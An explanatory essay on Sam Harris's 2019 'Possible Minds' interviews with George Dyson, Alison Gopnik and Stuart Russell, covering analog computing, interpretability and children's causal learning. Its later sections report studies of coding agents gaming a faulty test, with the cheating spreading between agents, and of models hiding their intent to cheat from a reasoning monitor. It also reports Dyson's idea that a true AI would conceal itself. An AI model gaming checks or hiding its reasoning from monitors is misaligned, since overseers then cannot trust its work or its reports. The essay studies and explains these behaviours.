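# George Dyson, Alison Gopnik and Stuart Russell on the future of AI: Sam Harris's "Possible Minds" interviews (2019)

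## What was the "Possible Minds" episode, and did the three guests debate each other?

*Making Sense* is a podcast by the American writer Sam Harris, who trained in philosophy and neuroscience. On 15 April 2019 he released episode 153, "Possible Minds", with three guests: the historian George Dyson, the psychologist Alison Gopnik and the computer scientist Stuart Russell. All three had written for *Possible Minds: Twenty-Five Ways of Looking at AI*, an anthology published that February, and Harris made the episode to introduce the book.

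Harris says that *Possible Minds* (2019) is the result of three interviews, which he runs one after another: Dyson, then Gopnik, then Russell. The guests never speak to each other, so anyone who wants to know where they disagree has to compare what each of them said and wrote separately. Harris does sometimes put guests together, as he did in March 2023 when he talked with Russell and the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus in *The Trouble with AI* (2023).

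The three guests have very different backgrounds. Dyson is not a scientist. He wrote two histories of computing, *Darwin Among the Machines* and *Turing's Cathedral*. In *AI That Evolves in the Wild*, a talk from the same year, Dyson (2019) introduces himself as a high-school dropout who looks in the past for stories that people forgot. Gopnik studies how young children learn, at the University of California, Berkeley, and her books include *The Philosophical Baby*. Russell, who teaches computer science at the same university, is the only one of the three whose job is building AI. He and Peter Norvig wrote *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach*, the most widely used textbook in the field.

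Russell is also the guest most listeners have not heard. The full episode runs three hours and fifty minutes in the audiobook edition of Harris's *Possible Minds*. On Harris's podcast feed (2019), full-length episodes are available only to subscribers. The free version runs for about 98 minutes and includes all of Dyson's interview and the first part of Gopnik's. It ends before the interview with Russell, who has spent the most time of the three on whether people can control the machines. His argument is freely available in his essay for the book and in the talks he gave around the same time.

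### The book and Norbert Wiener

John Brockman, who edited the anthology, runs Edge.org, an online salon where scientists write for the general public. He gave his 25 contributors a common starting point, *The Human Use of Human Beings* (1950), in which the mathematician Norbert Wiener explained cybernetics to ordinary readers. Wiener had founded the field, which studies control and communication in animals and machines.

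It is a sombre book. Wiener expected automation to unsettle working life. He also thought that authoritarian governments would exploit computers, and that democracies would become more authoritarian in response. He feared, too, that a machine that can learn and act on what it has learned need not decide as its makers would have, or in a way they could accept. He had a small real example in a checkers program by the engineer Arthur Samuel, which learned to beat Samuel. The philosopher Evan Selinger (2019) recounts in *Why Technologists Fail to Think of Moderation as a Virtue* that Wiener criticised corporations and the military and refused their money on principle, which did his career some harm.

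Brockman's contributors disagree about how well all this has aged. The physicist Seth Lloyd called his essay "Wrong, but More Relevant than Ever". The roboticist Rodney Brooks thinks the world is already in a worse mess than Wiener feared. The contributors also disagree about the danger from machines themselves, as the one-line summaries in Brockman's *Possible Minds* (2019) show. Jaan Tallinn, a co-developer of Skype, writes of "a runaway process that will likely kill everyone". The psychologist Steven Pinker argues that no law makes intelligent agents into "ruthless megalomaniacs". The philosopher Daniel Dennett would rather nobody built artificial conscious agents, since he thinks people need intelligent tools instead.

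The publisher's description of Brockman's anthology (2019) contrasts Russell, Tallinn and the physicist Max Tegmark, who are deeply worried about AI, with Brooks, Dennett and Pinker, who see things very differently. Harris invited Russell from the worried group but no one from the other. His other two guests, Dyson and Gopnik, appear on neither list and think that the quarrel, as usually put, rests on a wrong description of intelligence. Gopnik is closer to the calmer group. In *What AI Is Still Far From Figuring Out*, a newspaper column about the book, Gopnik (2019) wrote that neither immortality nor the end of the world seemed "terribly likely, at least in the near future". Dyson is harder to place, because he takes the danger seriously but has no faith in the remedies.

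Many reviewers liked the variety. The review in *Foreign Affairs*, excerpted in Edge (2019), called the collection "a fascinating map of AI's likely future". Kelsey Piper found the same variety alarming when she covered the book for Vox, together with Martin Ford's similar volume of interviews, *Architects of Intelligence*. The experts agreed that it mattered a great deal when general AI would arrive, how people would build it and whether it would be dangerous, but "they disagree on almost everything else, even basic definitions", she wrote in a passage that Mind Matters reprinted in *Artificial Intelligence* (2019). Surveys at the time put the arrival of general AI anywhere from 20 years to two centuries away.

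Brockman had asked his contributors to keep in mind the parable of the blind men and the elephant, as Bob Morris notes in his review of *Possible Minds*. Brockman meant it as an argument for having many perspectives, but Piper used it to criticize the book. She wrote that the contributors were at best blind men each holding a different part of the elephant. At worst they were walking into "a deadly mistake", because none of them treated their colleagues' disagreement as a reason to doubt themselves. Her criticism also applies fairly well to the podcast, where the three guests could all sound right because they never had to answer each other.

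Selinger, who reviewed the book for the *Los Angeles Review of Books*, objected instead that too many of the essays treat AI as a thing with powers of its own and focus on how far it will outstrip its creators. He found much less in them about the companies that decide what AI gets built and who benefits. Tallinn, for example, remarks that big corporations are nonhuman machines with their own interests, but proposes nothing to limit their power. Selinger borrows an explanation from the science-fiction writer Ted Chiang, who thinks technology executives imagine a superintelligent machine that will stop at nothing because that is how they run their own firms.

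This criticism of the volume seems fair, but it fits Harris's three guests less well. Selinger discusses eleven contributors and mentions none of the three. When Dyson was asked in 2019 whether he was recommending faith in the benevolence of AI, he said he was more suspicious than Wiener, and summed up Wiener's warning as "if you hand this over to the corporations, you're in trouble". Russell's favourite example of a machine out of control was the commercial software that picks what people see on social media.

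### What AI could do in early 2019

Three terms come up often in these arguments. An *objective* is the quantity or goal that a machine's makers build or train it to achieve, such as winning a game or getting clicks. A *neural network* is a program whose behaviour depends on many adjustable numbers. A training procedure tunes these numbers on data until the results are good, so nobody writes the program's rules by hand. *Artificial general intelligence*, or AGI, means a machine able to do most intellectual tasks at least as well as people. In the interviews, Harris usually uses the term to ask how far off such a machine is or what would happen if it arrived.

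AI's showpiece at the time was AlphaZero, a program from the London company DeepMind. Given the rules of chess, Go and the Japanese game shogi, and the objective of winning, it played against itself and used the results to tune a neural network until it could beat the best existing programs at each game. Neural networks had also transformed image recognition over the previous seven years, and by 2019 they could label photographs about as accurately as people on the standard test. In the opening of her review, which Edge reproduced as *How will AI change our lives?* (2019), Piper mentions two newer abilities, writing news articles and working on how proteins fold. OpenAI had announced GPT-2, which could continue a passage of text in fairly plausible prose, only days before the anthology came out, and ChatGPT was still more than three years away.

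None of these systems was anything like an AGI. No single one could both play chess, as AlphaZero did, and label photographs. Gopnik and Dyson are referring to this technology when they talk about what "AI" does.

The psychologist Daniel Kahneman thought that people in Brockman's circle were careless about this. In a comment in Edge's *The Possible Minds Conference*, he complained that the new AI was less than ten years old and moving so fast that descriptions of it were "dated almost before they are uttered". He thought it was trivial to say that current AI does not know what it is talking about, but that extending the claim to AI 30 years in the future required an argument, which he had not seen. He recalled that when somebody in the 1950s asked his teacher, the philosopher Yehoshua Bar-Hillel, whether computers would ever understand language, Bar-Hillel said "Never," and then explained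 that he meant at least 50 years.

Kahneman's distinction is useful for following the episode because some of the guests' claims are about the programs of 2019 and others are about what any machine could ever be. The guests don't always say when they switch.

### Where the guests did meet

Gopnik and Russell appeared together seven weeks before the episode. On 25 February 2019 the Long Now Foundation, a San Francisco organisation that promotes long-term thinking, held an evening on the book at the SFJAZZ Center. According to the foundation's page for Brockman's *Possible Minds* event (2019), Brockman interviewed Brooks, Gopnik and Russell. Kevin Kelly, the founding executive editor of *Wired*, then led a discussion with the whole group. Dyson was not on the programme.

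One audience member published some of the best lines as *The Long Now Panel on Possible Minds*. In these notes, Gopnik says that deep learning, the training of neural networks with many layers, is good at finding statistical structure in huge data sets but shows its limits when it has to come up with something new. Russell talks about software that chooses posts to maximise clicks and ends up changing the people who click. Both could be right, because Gopnik is describing something the programs cannot do and Russell is describing harm from what they can already do. The only argument in the notes is between Russell and the audience member, who disputed his account of the feedback loop. The notes contain only a handful of quotations from a long evening, so they can't settle what else passed between Gopnik and Russell.

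Gopnik and Russell were already connected through the Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI) at Berkeley, which Russell had founded to work on keeping AI beneficial to people. CHAI's notice of the episode, *Stuart Russell and Alison Gopnik Featured in Sam Harris' Podcast* (2019), calls them "two CHAI PIs", meaning principal investigators, the senior researchers who lead its projects. Although Gopnik may doubt that an AI catastrophe is close, she held a senior role at a centre that exists to prevent one.

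Dyson and Gopnik met at a two-and-a-half-day conference that Brockman organised in Morris, Connecticut, as a follow-up to the book. Edge published the fifteen talks during 2019, each with the discussion that followed it. These discussions are the closest thing to a debate between any two of Harris's guests that is now available in full.

Dyson and Gopnik did not really debate after Gopnik's talk, *A Separate Kind of Intelligence* (2019). Dyson spoke twice, both times about killer whales. He said that grandmothers educate the young ones, and that one grandmother had just died off Vancouver Island at the age of 105. Gopnik was delighted, since she had been arguing that long childhoods and devoted elders go together with intelligence. Her main disagreement that day was with the computer designer Danny Hillis, who did not see why a machine should need a childhood.

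The discussion of Dyson's talk came closer to a real disagreement. Most of the objections came from Hillis and the other engineers and physicists, who disputed his use of the word "analog". Gopnik made a more interesting point late in the discussion. She said that Alan Turing had in effect modelled the computer on a person consciously working through a calculation in words, and that almost nothing else in the brain seems to work like that. Yet machines built on this "little tiny bit on top" turned out to process vision and create images, which she called a remarkable fact that nobody could have known in advance. She had granted Dyson's premise that brains are mostly not digital, but if digital machines can do so much anyway, it is less clear why the premise should matter. Neither she nor Dyson pursued the point.

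Russell was not at Morris, so he and Dyson, the two guests with the most to argue about, met neither in Harris's episode nor at either of these events. Edge thanks both men, along with Gopnik and dozens of others, for taking part in earlier meetings and dinners, but doesn't say who attended together. Dyson's and Russell's essays directly conflict. Russell wants AI that engineers can prove to be beneficial, but in the extract from Dyson's essay that the Long Now Foundation published, Dyson writes, "Provably 'good' A.I. is a myth."

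Dyson's reason is that any system complicated enough to behave intelligently will be too complicated to understand. He expects real machine intelligence to be analog and to grow up without anyone having planned it. Gopnik compares AI with a four-year-old, who explores the world and works out cause and effect in ways that the programs of 2019 could not. Russell fears very capable machines that pursue a fixed objective people have specified badly. He wants to replace them with machines that start out unsure what people want and learn it from what people do.

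## Is Dyson right that real machine intelligence will be analog and unplanned?

Dyson's argument, set out most fully in his essay *The Third Law* (2019), starts from the brain. *Digital computing* works with discrete symbols, in practice bits, under a stored program. *Analog computing* works with quantities that vary continuously, such as voltage or the frequency of pulses. To find the middle of a road digitally, you measure the width and halve the number, which is accurate to the nearest mark on your tape. To find it by analog means, you stretch a string across the road and fold it in half. Dyson thinks brains are closer to analog computers. They have no code, and what they have learned is stored in the connections between neurons.

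Nature does use digital code, in DNA, and Dyson calls a cell's genetic system a stored-program computer. But he thinks organisms use code for storage and copying, and analog systems for control, because analog systems tolerate errors. In an earlier essay, *Analog...The Revolution That Dares Not Speak Its Name* (2015), he explained that anyone can change a digital instruction completely with one click. That is useful to evolution, which works over generations, but he calls it "a crippling handicap" for controlling behaviour from one millisecond to the next.

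Dyson gives a largely historical explanation for why everyone builds digital machines. After the Second World War, the mathematician John von Neumann led a group in Princeton that built one of the first stored-program computers. Hydrogen-bomb calculations were among its first jobs, and engineers elsewhere copied the design, in which a processor fetches one instruction at a time from memory. A design that suited bomb physics doesn't necessarily suit thinking. Dyson told the Morris conference that von Neumann's only patent was for a quite different, brain-like machine.

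Dyson sees analog computing returning from two directions. From below, drones, self-driving cars and phones are creating demand for "neuromorphic" chips, whose circuits form a neural network directly instead of simulating one. From above, very large networks such as search engines run on digital parts but handle bits in bulk, by how many arrive and how often, much as a vacuum tube handles electrons. These networks are unpredictable even though their individual processors are predictable, and nobody designed them to be intelligent.

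### The traffic map

Dyson's best example is a live map of road traffic. Drivers get the map free, and in exchange their phones report their location and speed. The company behind the map pools these reports to show drivers where traffic is slow. Drivers then change their routes to avoid the jams, which moves the jams, and their phones report that too. The map began as a picture of the traffic and now also steers it, with no dispatcher. In Dyson's words, there is no "controlling model of the system except the system itself".

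He finds a precedent for this in the Cold War. In the 1950s the United States built SAGE, an air-defence network that needed an up-to-date map of all commercial flights to pick out hostile aircraft. SAGE led to Sabre, the first live airline reservation system, which started as a record of available seats and ended up influencing where airliners flew.

The feedback loop is real, but Dyson understates the role of the program in it. A navigation company stores a map of the roads on its servers and calculates routes with algorithms that its engineers wrote. The engineers could change the rules at any time, for instance to keep cars away from schools. Nobody planned the resulting pattern of traffic, but markets also produce unplanned patterns, and few people would call a market a mind. Dyson might answer that he is more worried about control than about intelligence, and the example illustrates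 that worry quite well.

His other example has aged better. Suppose you have digitised every book and email and want to capture what it all means. Dyson says meaning among people isn't logical, so the best you can do is compile a weighted map of how everything connects and let people query it. He had a search engine in mind, but this is also a very good loose description of what a language model learns from text. Edge posted the essay on 12 February 2019, two days before OpenAI announced GPT-2.

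### Three laws and a loophole

Dyson offers three laws of artificial intelligence. The first, which he credits to the British cyberneticist W. Ross Ashby, is that an effective control system must be as complex as the system it controls. The second, from von Neumann, is that a complex system is its own simplest description, so trying to describe its behaviour formally only makes things more complicated. The third, Dyson's own, is that "any system complicated enough to behave intelligently will be too complicated to understand".

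Ashby's law of requisite variety is more modest than Dyson's version. Suppose a regulator faces *D* possible disturbances and has *R* possible responses, and suppose that under any one response, different disturbances lead to different outcomes. Then the regulator cannot get the number of possible outcomes below *D*/*R*. With eight disturbances and two responses, at least four outcomes remain. The regulator needs only enough variety to match the disturbances that affect whatever it is trying to hold steady, which can be far less than the complexity of the whole system. For example, a thermostat that can only switch the heating on or off keeps a house at a bearable temperature, though the house and the family in it are much more complicated than the thermostat. Dyson's wording makes controlling a complicated machine look hopeless, but under Ashby's law, whether control is possible depends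 on how much of the machine's behaviour somebody needs to control.

The third law isn't a theorem either. Dyson gives no measure of complication and doesn't say what would count as understanding. He is more interested in the law's loophole, which is that people can build things they don't understand. Farmers, for example, bred sheepdogs for centuries without knowing any genetics. The law is therefore no comfort to people who reason that nobody can build intelligence yet because nobody understands it. Dyson concludes that programmers can never close the loophole, however closely they supervise their algorithms, which is why he calls provably good AI a myth.

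The loophole has held up extremely well. The engineers who trained today's language models could not have explained beforehand how the result would work.

### "Definitely making too much of it"

At Morris, Dyson said that he was a naturalist, interested in "AI that evolves in the wild" rather than domesticated AI, "the stuff that people are trying to sell". By wild AI he meant what grows out of the internet's traffic while people are building something else. He then argued from the mathematics of infinity. A line contains uncountably many points, and so does any piece you cut from it, so "the smallest analog system has the full power of the continuum". In his view, digital machines would always be limited to the countable, even though the world was adding 30 trillion transistors a second.

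Danny Hillis asked whether Dyson was making too much of the distinction between continuous and discrete. "Oh, I'm definitely making too much of it," Dyson said. The others then explained why.

Hillis's objection was about noise, which every physical signal has. Analog engineers deal with it by filtering out certain frequencies and digital engineers by disallowing the values in between, and either method can reach whatever precision you like. Hillis considers the choice between them an engineering matter with no bearing on what a machine can think. He agreed that the industry has overdone digital, which uses a great deal of power. When Dyson repeated that half of a continuous infinity is still a full infinity, Hillis replied that halving an analog signal gives you twice as much noise per signal. The physicist Neil Gershenfeld added that physics determines exactly how much power it takes to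 keep an analog signal within bounds.

Seth Lloyd thought that Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, had settled the question in the 1940s. Shannon proved that a continuous signal with limited power can carry only a finite amount of information when there is noise. For the standard kind of random noise, the limit is ½ · log₂(1 + *S*/*N*) bits per sample, where *S*/*N* is the power of the signal divided by the power of the noise. If the signal is 1,000 times stronger than the noise, the limit is ½ · log₂(1001), or about 5 bits. A telephone line with that ratio and a bandwidth of 3,000 hertz needs 6,000 samples a second, so it can carry at most about 30,000 bits a second. To get 10 bits per sample, the signal would have to be about a million times stronger than the noise. A continuous signal may have infinitely many possible values, but noise makes nearly all of that detail impossible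 for a brain or a chip to use.

Tom Griffiths, who studies human and machine learning, argued that natural systems become digital when they have to cope with noise. Speech is a continuous sound, but listeners divide it into a small set of phonemes and combine them into words. He also described an experiment by Simon Kirby and colleagues in which people copied tunes others played on slide whistles, which can glide through any pitch. As the tunes passed from person to person, they soon turned into combinations of a few repeated elements. These examples count against Dyson's claim that nature uses digital code for storage but not for running behaviour.

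By then Dyson had moved to a different claim, that nature builds intelligent systems without any programming. Rodney Brooks said that what matters in any machine, analog or digital, is how it is organised, and Hillis pointed out that people use "analog" for several unrelated things. It can mean that the signals are continuous, that the machine's structure mirrors the thing it models, as a map mirrors a landscape, or that the machine has no separately stored program because its way of working is built into its structure. Hillis noted that digital circuits can also mirror what they model. The string across the road is analog in all three senses. Brains come close, though a neuron either fires or doesn't. The traffic map runs stored programs on digital phones and servers, so it counts as analog only because it mirrors the traffic.

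Dyson tends to establish one of these claims and then conclude another. He is right that brains have no separate program, but it doesn't follow that a thinking machine needs continuous signals. Gopnik's remark at the same session about how much people had got out of machines modelled on conscious calculation also counts against him. She suggested that step-by-step thought may come from tool use and planning, where a person has to put actions in order to reach a goal. Seeing has no such structure, she said, but digital machines have learned to do it.

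### What today's systems run on

If "analog" means continuous signals, the evidence since 2019 has gone against Dyson. The leading AI systems run on digital processors. Even Intel's Loihi, one of the best-known families of neuromorphic chips, uses digital circuits. Analog AI chips do exist. In 2023 IBM researchers used five of them to run a speech-recognition network with 45 million adjustable numbers, each stored as an electrical property of the chip's material. Large language models are far larger, with hundreds of billions of these numbers.

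*AI and You*, a podcast that interviewed Dyson after his 2020 book *Analogia*, reports that he thinks computer companies are missing out on analog computing. The chip industry might simply be stuck in its habits, but Geoffrey Hinton, who shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics for his work on neural networks, has a better explanation for why it has stayed digital. In the abstract of a 2023 talk, *Will Digital Intelligence Replace Biological Intelligence?*, he agrees that analog hardware could run on very little power by exploiting the quirks of each chip. But whatever the machine learns then depends on those quirks, so the knowledge is lost when the chip fails. The only way to pass it on is to have a younger machine imitate the older one's outputs, which Hinton calls "a slow and painful process".

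Digital copies avoid these problems. Thousands of identical networks can each process different data and compute changes to their numbers. They then average the changes, so every copy gets what all of them learned. Digital machines can also use backpropagation, the standard method of calculating how much each number contributed to an error. In 2023 it scaled much better than any method known for analog hardware. Hinton repeated the argument about copies in a July 2025 interview, which Digital Watch published as *Are we creating alien beings?* (2025).

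Dyson and Hinton agree that the knowledge in an analog machine cannot be separated from its hardware. Dyson considers this the secret of the brain, while Hinton considers it the brain's great weakness. Engineering results so far favour Hinton's view, but a much better way of training analog chips could reverse that, because the chips would save a lot of power.

Dyson was much closer to right about programming. Nobody wrote the rules by which a language model answers a question. He told the Morris audience that in an analog control system there is no program where "you can change a bit here and get a different outcome". That is about right for most of the numbers in a large neural network, because changing one of them does almost nothing. But those numbers are stored in a file, so engineers can copy them, run them elsewhere or restore last week's version, which nobody can do with a brain.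 The people who train networks also wrote the training procedure, so Dyson went too far in *Analogia* when he declared that there was no longer "any identifiable algorithm at the helm", a passage quoted in The Marginalian's *Trees, Whales, and Our Digital Future* (2021).

Dyson was also wrong about where to look for AI. The AI that arrived was the domesticated kind, which companies trained at great expense and sell by subscription.

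### Networks that do what nobody planned

In his 2015 essay, Dyson put his hopes in "non-deterministic networks of deterministic machines". Researchers can now experiment on such networks, because companies have begun to use AI agents in teams. An agent here is a language model that uses tools to read files, write code and run tests.

Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, describes 17 experiments with 20,111 agents. Each agent got a programming problema with one faulty test that correct code would fail. Agents were told not to use tricks to pass the test and to report any task they could not complete. Of the agents working alone, 7% cheated. Agents in teams could read a record of their teammates' work. When the record contained a cheat marked "accepted", 94% of the agents who saw it cheated too, compared with 4% of those who saw only honest work.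 Rejecting the cheats only partly helped. An AI reviewer approved just 1 of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents who then saw a cheat in the record, nearly always marked "rejected", still cheated.

Vaid also built networks of 256 agents, in which each agent saw the code of six neighbours, and planted one cheater in each network. On the first problem, 11% of agents cheated in the next round and 30% did three rounds after that. Among agents with a cheating neighbour, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the rest. No engineer planned this spread, and anyone who tested the agents one at a time would have missed most of it.

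That supports Dyson on unplanned behaviour, and it comes from entirely digital machines. It lends less support to the idea that such systems are beyond understanding, because Vaid learned a good deal about the causes by changing one thing at a time. In the first round of the team experiment, when the record was still empty, 33% of agents cheated. This depended on a single sentence in the instructions, which said that code passing the visible tests would be accepted. With that sentence, 30 of 68 lone agents cheated, while only 4 of 68 team agents did without it. Warnings from honest agents kept cheating in the networks to 12% instead of 30%. One model, Claude Opus 5.5, never cheated.

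The experiments are a limited test of Dyson's claim. Vaid planted the first cheat in most of them, four-fifths of the agents ran on a single OpenAI model, and every task was a programming problem with one faulty test. When the big networks moved on to a second problem, all 3,055 agents followed the rule. Copying a neighbour's trick is also very different from a mind emerging.

### Can anyone understand a system that behaves intelligently?

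Researchers in interpretability, the study of what goes on inside neural networks, are in effect testing Dyson's third law. In 2024 a team at Anthropic found a pattern of activity in a Claude model that represented the Golden Gate Bridge. When they turned it up, the model mentioned the bridge in answers about almost anything. So researchers can sometimes find a meaningful part of a network and change it with a predictable result. In 2025 Anthropic's researchers traced the steps by which a Claude model reached its answers, and reported that the method gave a satisfying account for about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

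Vaid's study includes a small example of the same kind of work. Vaid trained a probe, a simple detector that reads a network's internal activity, to recognise when Llama-3.1-8B, a fairly small open model, had been told that cheating was allowed. On a scale where 0 meant working alone and 1 meant explicit permission, the probe's reading was 0.49 when the model saw a cheat labelled as accepted and 0.35 when it saw the same cheat without a label. The model seems to have treated the record as partial permission, but the margins of error overlap, so the effect of the label itself is uncertain.

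Dyson's third law still holds if understanding means a complete account of everything a network does. But nobody understands a car engine or a human kidney that completely, and mechanics can still fix engines and doctors can still treat kidneys. Partial understanding of an intelligent system is clearly possible, and Dyson's wording doesn't allow for it.

### Would a true AI hide itself?

Dyson's strangest claim is that a real artificial intelligence would be clever enough to hide. He made it in 2015 and again at Morris, where he reversed the Turing test so that a machine passes if it is "intelligent enough not to reveal its intelligence". He borrowed the idea from a mathematician who had used von Neumann's game theory to argue that if God exists, the payoff is higher when she stays hidden. Dyson said he had faith that AI already existed, and he added that we don't want proof.

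It is hard to say what could count against the idea that a hidden AI exists. We should expect to see nothing whether or not it exists, so someone who gave the idea a one-in-a-thousand chance yesterday should give it the same chance today. Dyson defended the idea by saying that a lack of proof is not proof of absence. That is true, but the same argument could equally be used to defend belief in ghosts.

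The empirical part of Dyson's claim is that intelligent machines will conceal what they can do. Current models mostly show their abilities to anyone who types a question. Dyson could reply that these models aren't true AI, but that would make concealment part of his definition. Models do sometimes conceal something narrower, their intention to cheat. Vaid recounts an experiment in which Bowen Baker and colleagues (2025) penalized models during training whenever a monitor detected signs of cheating in their written reasoning. Under strong training, the models kept cheating but wrote reasoning that hid their intention. The researchers caught them because the cheating still showed in what the models did. An AI hidden in the internet would presumably leave traces too, such as the use of computing power that no known program accounts for. Dyson hasn't said which traces to look for, so this part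 of his claim can't yet be tested.

Dyson has since turned to a more ordinary worry, about the AI that people are trying to sell. In the National Academies' profile *George Dyson*, written after *Analogia*, he is less concerned with an apocalypse than with "Good AI" that works so well that people gradually hand over their judgment and even their curiosity to it.

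## Do machines learn the way a four-year-old does, and does it matter?

Gopnik is interested in how a thinking machine learns, and less interested than Dyson in what it is made of. Her essay for the anthology, "AIs Versus Four-Year-Olds", also appeared in Smithsonian magazine as *Will A.I. Ever Be Smarter Than a Four-Year-Old?* It starts from the problem of induction, which is how anyone gets so much abstract knowledge from so little data. People receive only light on the retina and vibrations of air at the eardrum, yet four-year-olds know about plants, machines, other people's wishes and even dinosaurs.

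Philosophers have given two main answers, and AI researchers have tried both. Aristotle thought learning starts with the senses. On this view, a learner with enough examples can find patterns in the data, then patterns among those patterns, and may need nothing else. Plato thought people must already have abstract ideas. His modern followers think evolution supplied these ideas, and that learners use them to form hypotheses, which they check against the data. Neural networks use Aristotle's approach. Bayesian programs are closer to Plato's, because programmers build in a model of how the data are produced and the program calculates which causes are most probable.

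Gopnik gives the example of an Aristotelian spam filter, which gets millions of labelled messages and learns that spam tends to have long lists of recipients or mention million-dollar prizes. Then an email arrives from the editor of the *Journal of Clinical Biology*, offering to publish an article by her. It has none of the usual features, but Gopnik is suspicious at once. She knows that spammers exploit greed, that some journals now charge their authors, and that she does nothing resembling clinical biology. She needs only one example because she already has a theory of where spam comes from.

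Building knowledge into a program requires somebody to supply concepts such as greed, and even then there are far too many possible hypotheses to check. The approach can work very well on a small problem. Brenden Lake and colleagues gave a program a general model of how people draw letters, stroke by stroke, and it learned unfamiliar characters much better than a neural network did from the same data. Gopnik thinks children somehow combine the two approaches. They generalise from one or two examples but also get new concepts from the data, and she admits that scientists have "almost no idea how".

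### Addy chess

Gopnik thought the programs of 2019 generalised badly. A DeepMind program taught itself Atari video games from the screen and the score. It became very good at several but failed completely at others that people find just as easy. Image recognisers needed millions of labelled pictures to learn categories that a toddler picks up from a few.

In the interview she also described "Addy chess", her grandson's version of the game, in which he throws the pieces in the wastebasket. AlphaZero could beat anyone alive at ordinary chess, but it couldn't pick up a piece, and grasping small objects of different shapes was very hard for robots at the time. Its makers had also given it the objective of winning, and it couldn't choose a different one, such as having fun throwing the pieces away.

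Harris replied that machines don't stop at the human level, and that an ability becomes superhuman as soon as engineers automate it. That is true of arithmetic, but chess is a poor example. Programs played chess badly in the 1950s and did not beat a world champion in a match until 1997. How long a machine stays at a child's or an adult's level seems to depend a great deal on the ability.

### Childhood as a wide search

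Gopnik's own theory of what the programs lacked is about childhood. Any learner faces an *explore-exploit trade-off* between trying new possibilities and using what already works. Someone who always goes to the same restaurant never finds a better one, but trying a new place every night means eating many bad dinners. In her talk at Morris, Gopnik suggested that evolution split the two between stages of life, with children exploring while adults feed them and later exploiting what they found. Young chimpanzees produce as much food as they eat by age seven, but people in foraging societies take until about fifteen.

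She compares this with *simulated annealing*, a method that computer scientists borrowed from metallurgy. The program holds one solution at a time and keeps proposing changes to it. It always accepts an improvement, and it accepts a change that makes the solution worse by Δ with probability e^(−Δ/*T*), where *T* is the "temperature" of the search. If Δ is 2, the program accepts the change 61% of the time at a temperature of 4, but only 2% of the time at a temperature of 0.5. A hot search wanders widely, sometimes away from good solutions, while a cold one makes small improvements to its current solution. Starting hot and cooling slowly gives the program a chance to find the right region before it narrows its search.

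On this view, much of what looks wrong with four-year-olds is useful. Being noisy, impulsive and easily distracted makes them terrible at carrying out a plan but quite good at collecting data.

Machines can also start with a wide search and then narrow it. Machine-learning researchers told Gopnik that they use such cooling schedules all the time, and Neil Gershenfeld described newer algorithms that sample widely, estimate where the good solutions are and then sample more narrowly. The bigger difference in 2019 was that most AI systems learned from whatever data people gave them, while children choose their own data and will, as Gopnik put it, "spend calories and energy in order to turn out to be wrong".

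Some programmers were already trying to copy this, and she told Harris about agents that earn a reward when their predictions fail. In 2017 Deepak Pathak and colleagues at Berkeley built one that predicted what it would see after each move and got a reward in proportion to its error. It learned to get through about 30% of the first level of *Super Mario Bros.* without any reward from the game itself. But an agent like this may stay in front of a television showing static, because it can never predict the next frame. Children get bored of static, so they can't be looking only for things they fail to predict.

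### The machine that needs two blocks

The best-known evidence that children are more open to odd ideas comes from experiments with a toy box that lights up and plays music. In *When children are better (or at least more open-minded) learners than adults* (2014), Lucas, Bridgers, Gopnik and colleagues tested how people work out the rule behind such a box. The experimenters said that some objects were "blickets", which had "blicketness" inside them. One blicket is enough to start the box under the ordinary rule, but the unusual rule requires two together.

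In the second experiment, 25 children with an average age of nearly five and 28 Berkeley undergraduates watched demonstrations of the unusual rule. Single objects did nothing, but one particular pair set the machine off. The experimenter then introduced three new objects, D, E and F. D failed three times on its own and E failed once. D and F together set the machine off twice, and all three together set it off once. Nobody saw F tried alone. F must be a blicket if one is enough to start the machine, and D probably is too if it takes two. When the experimenter asked which objects would turn the machine on, 21 of the 25 children chose a combination, while 18 of the 28 adults chose a single object.

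Another 25 children saw demonstrations of the ordinary rule, and none of them chose more than one object, so the earlier children weren't simply piling objects on the machine. Adults made the same mistake in a version without the machine, where flowers made a toy bear sneeze. None of the 27 adults classed the flower that corresponded to D as the sneeze-causing kind.

Lucas and colleagues explain the result with Bayes' theorem. A *prior* is how probable a learner thinks a hypothesis is before seeing the new evidence, and the learner updates it by multiplying the prior odds by the strength of that evidence. Suppose the demonstrations favour the unusual rule by 8 to 1. An adult who has spent years with light switches and doorbells might give that rule a prior of 5%, or odds of 5 to 95. The evidence raises the odds to 40 to 95, or about 30%, so the adult still thinks the ordinary rule is more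 likely. A child who reasons just as correctly from the same evidence, but starts with a prior of 50%, ends up at 8 to 1, or about 89%.

The 50% prior is only an illustration. Some participants saw the new objects without any demonstrations first, and the children in that group also preferred the ordinary rule. But the explanation doesn't require a child to start out neutral. With a prior of 20%, the same evidence raises the probability to 67%.

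Annealing is a rival explanation, in which children have the same priors as adults but search at a higher temperature. Gopnik, Griffiths and Lucas (2015), in *When Younger Learners Can Be Better (or at Least More Open-Minded)*, point out that a higher temperature flattens the prior but also weakens the evidence. In the simplest version, doubling the temperature means taking the square root of the final odds. That moves the adult in the example from 30% to 39%, and no temperature, however high, would raise the figure above 50%. So a higher temperature alone doesn't easily explain why 21 of 25 children chose combinations. It could still help children reach an idea that an adult never considers. The experiment couldn't separate the two explanations, and both may be partly right.

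Other studies show the same pattern. Gopnik and colleagues describe one in which dolls played on a skateboard or avoided it. Four-year-olds explained this by the doll's character or by the situation, whichever fitted the evidence, but six-year-olds blamed character even when the evidence pointed to the situation. In another study, toddlers worked out that a machine responded to pairs of matching blocks, but three-year-olds given the same task did no better than chance.

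### How current models do on children's tests

*Comparing Machines and Children* (2023) reports that Google's LaMDA did worst at causal reasoning and very badly on a version of the 2014 experiment. The paper suggests that such learning may need real exploration, which text can't provide. By 2025, models had improved but made the same mistake as adults. According to *Separable Pathways for Causal Reasoning* (2026), Anthony GX-Chen and colleagues found that language-model agents reliably discovered the ordinary rule but missed the unusual one.

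The newest comparison, which Gopnik co-authored, is *Human Adults and LLMs as Scientists* (Samiei, Yiu and colleagues, 2026). It let people and models run their own tests on a machine with four objects, called "nexioms" so that nobody could rely on having heard of blickets. The 16 possible sets of objects and two possible rules gave 32 hypotheses. When the unusual rule applied, 34 of 51 adults found both the rule and the right objects. GPT-5 did so in 22 of 24 trials, GPT-5 mini succeeded in 15, Gemini 2.5 Flash in 10, and the weakest model, DeepSeek's chat model, in one.

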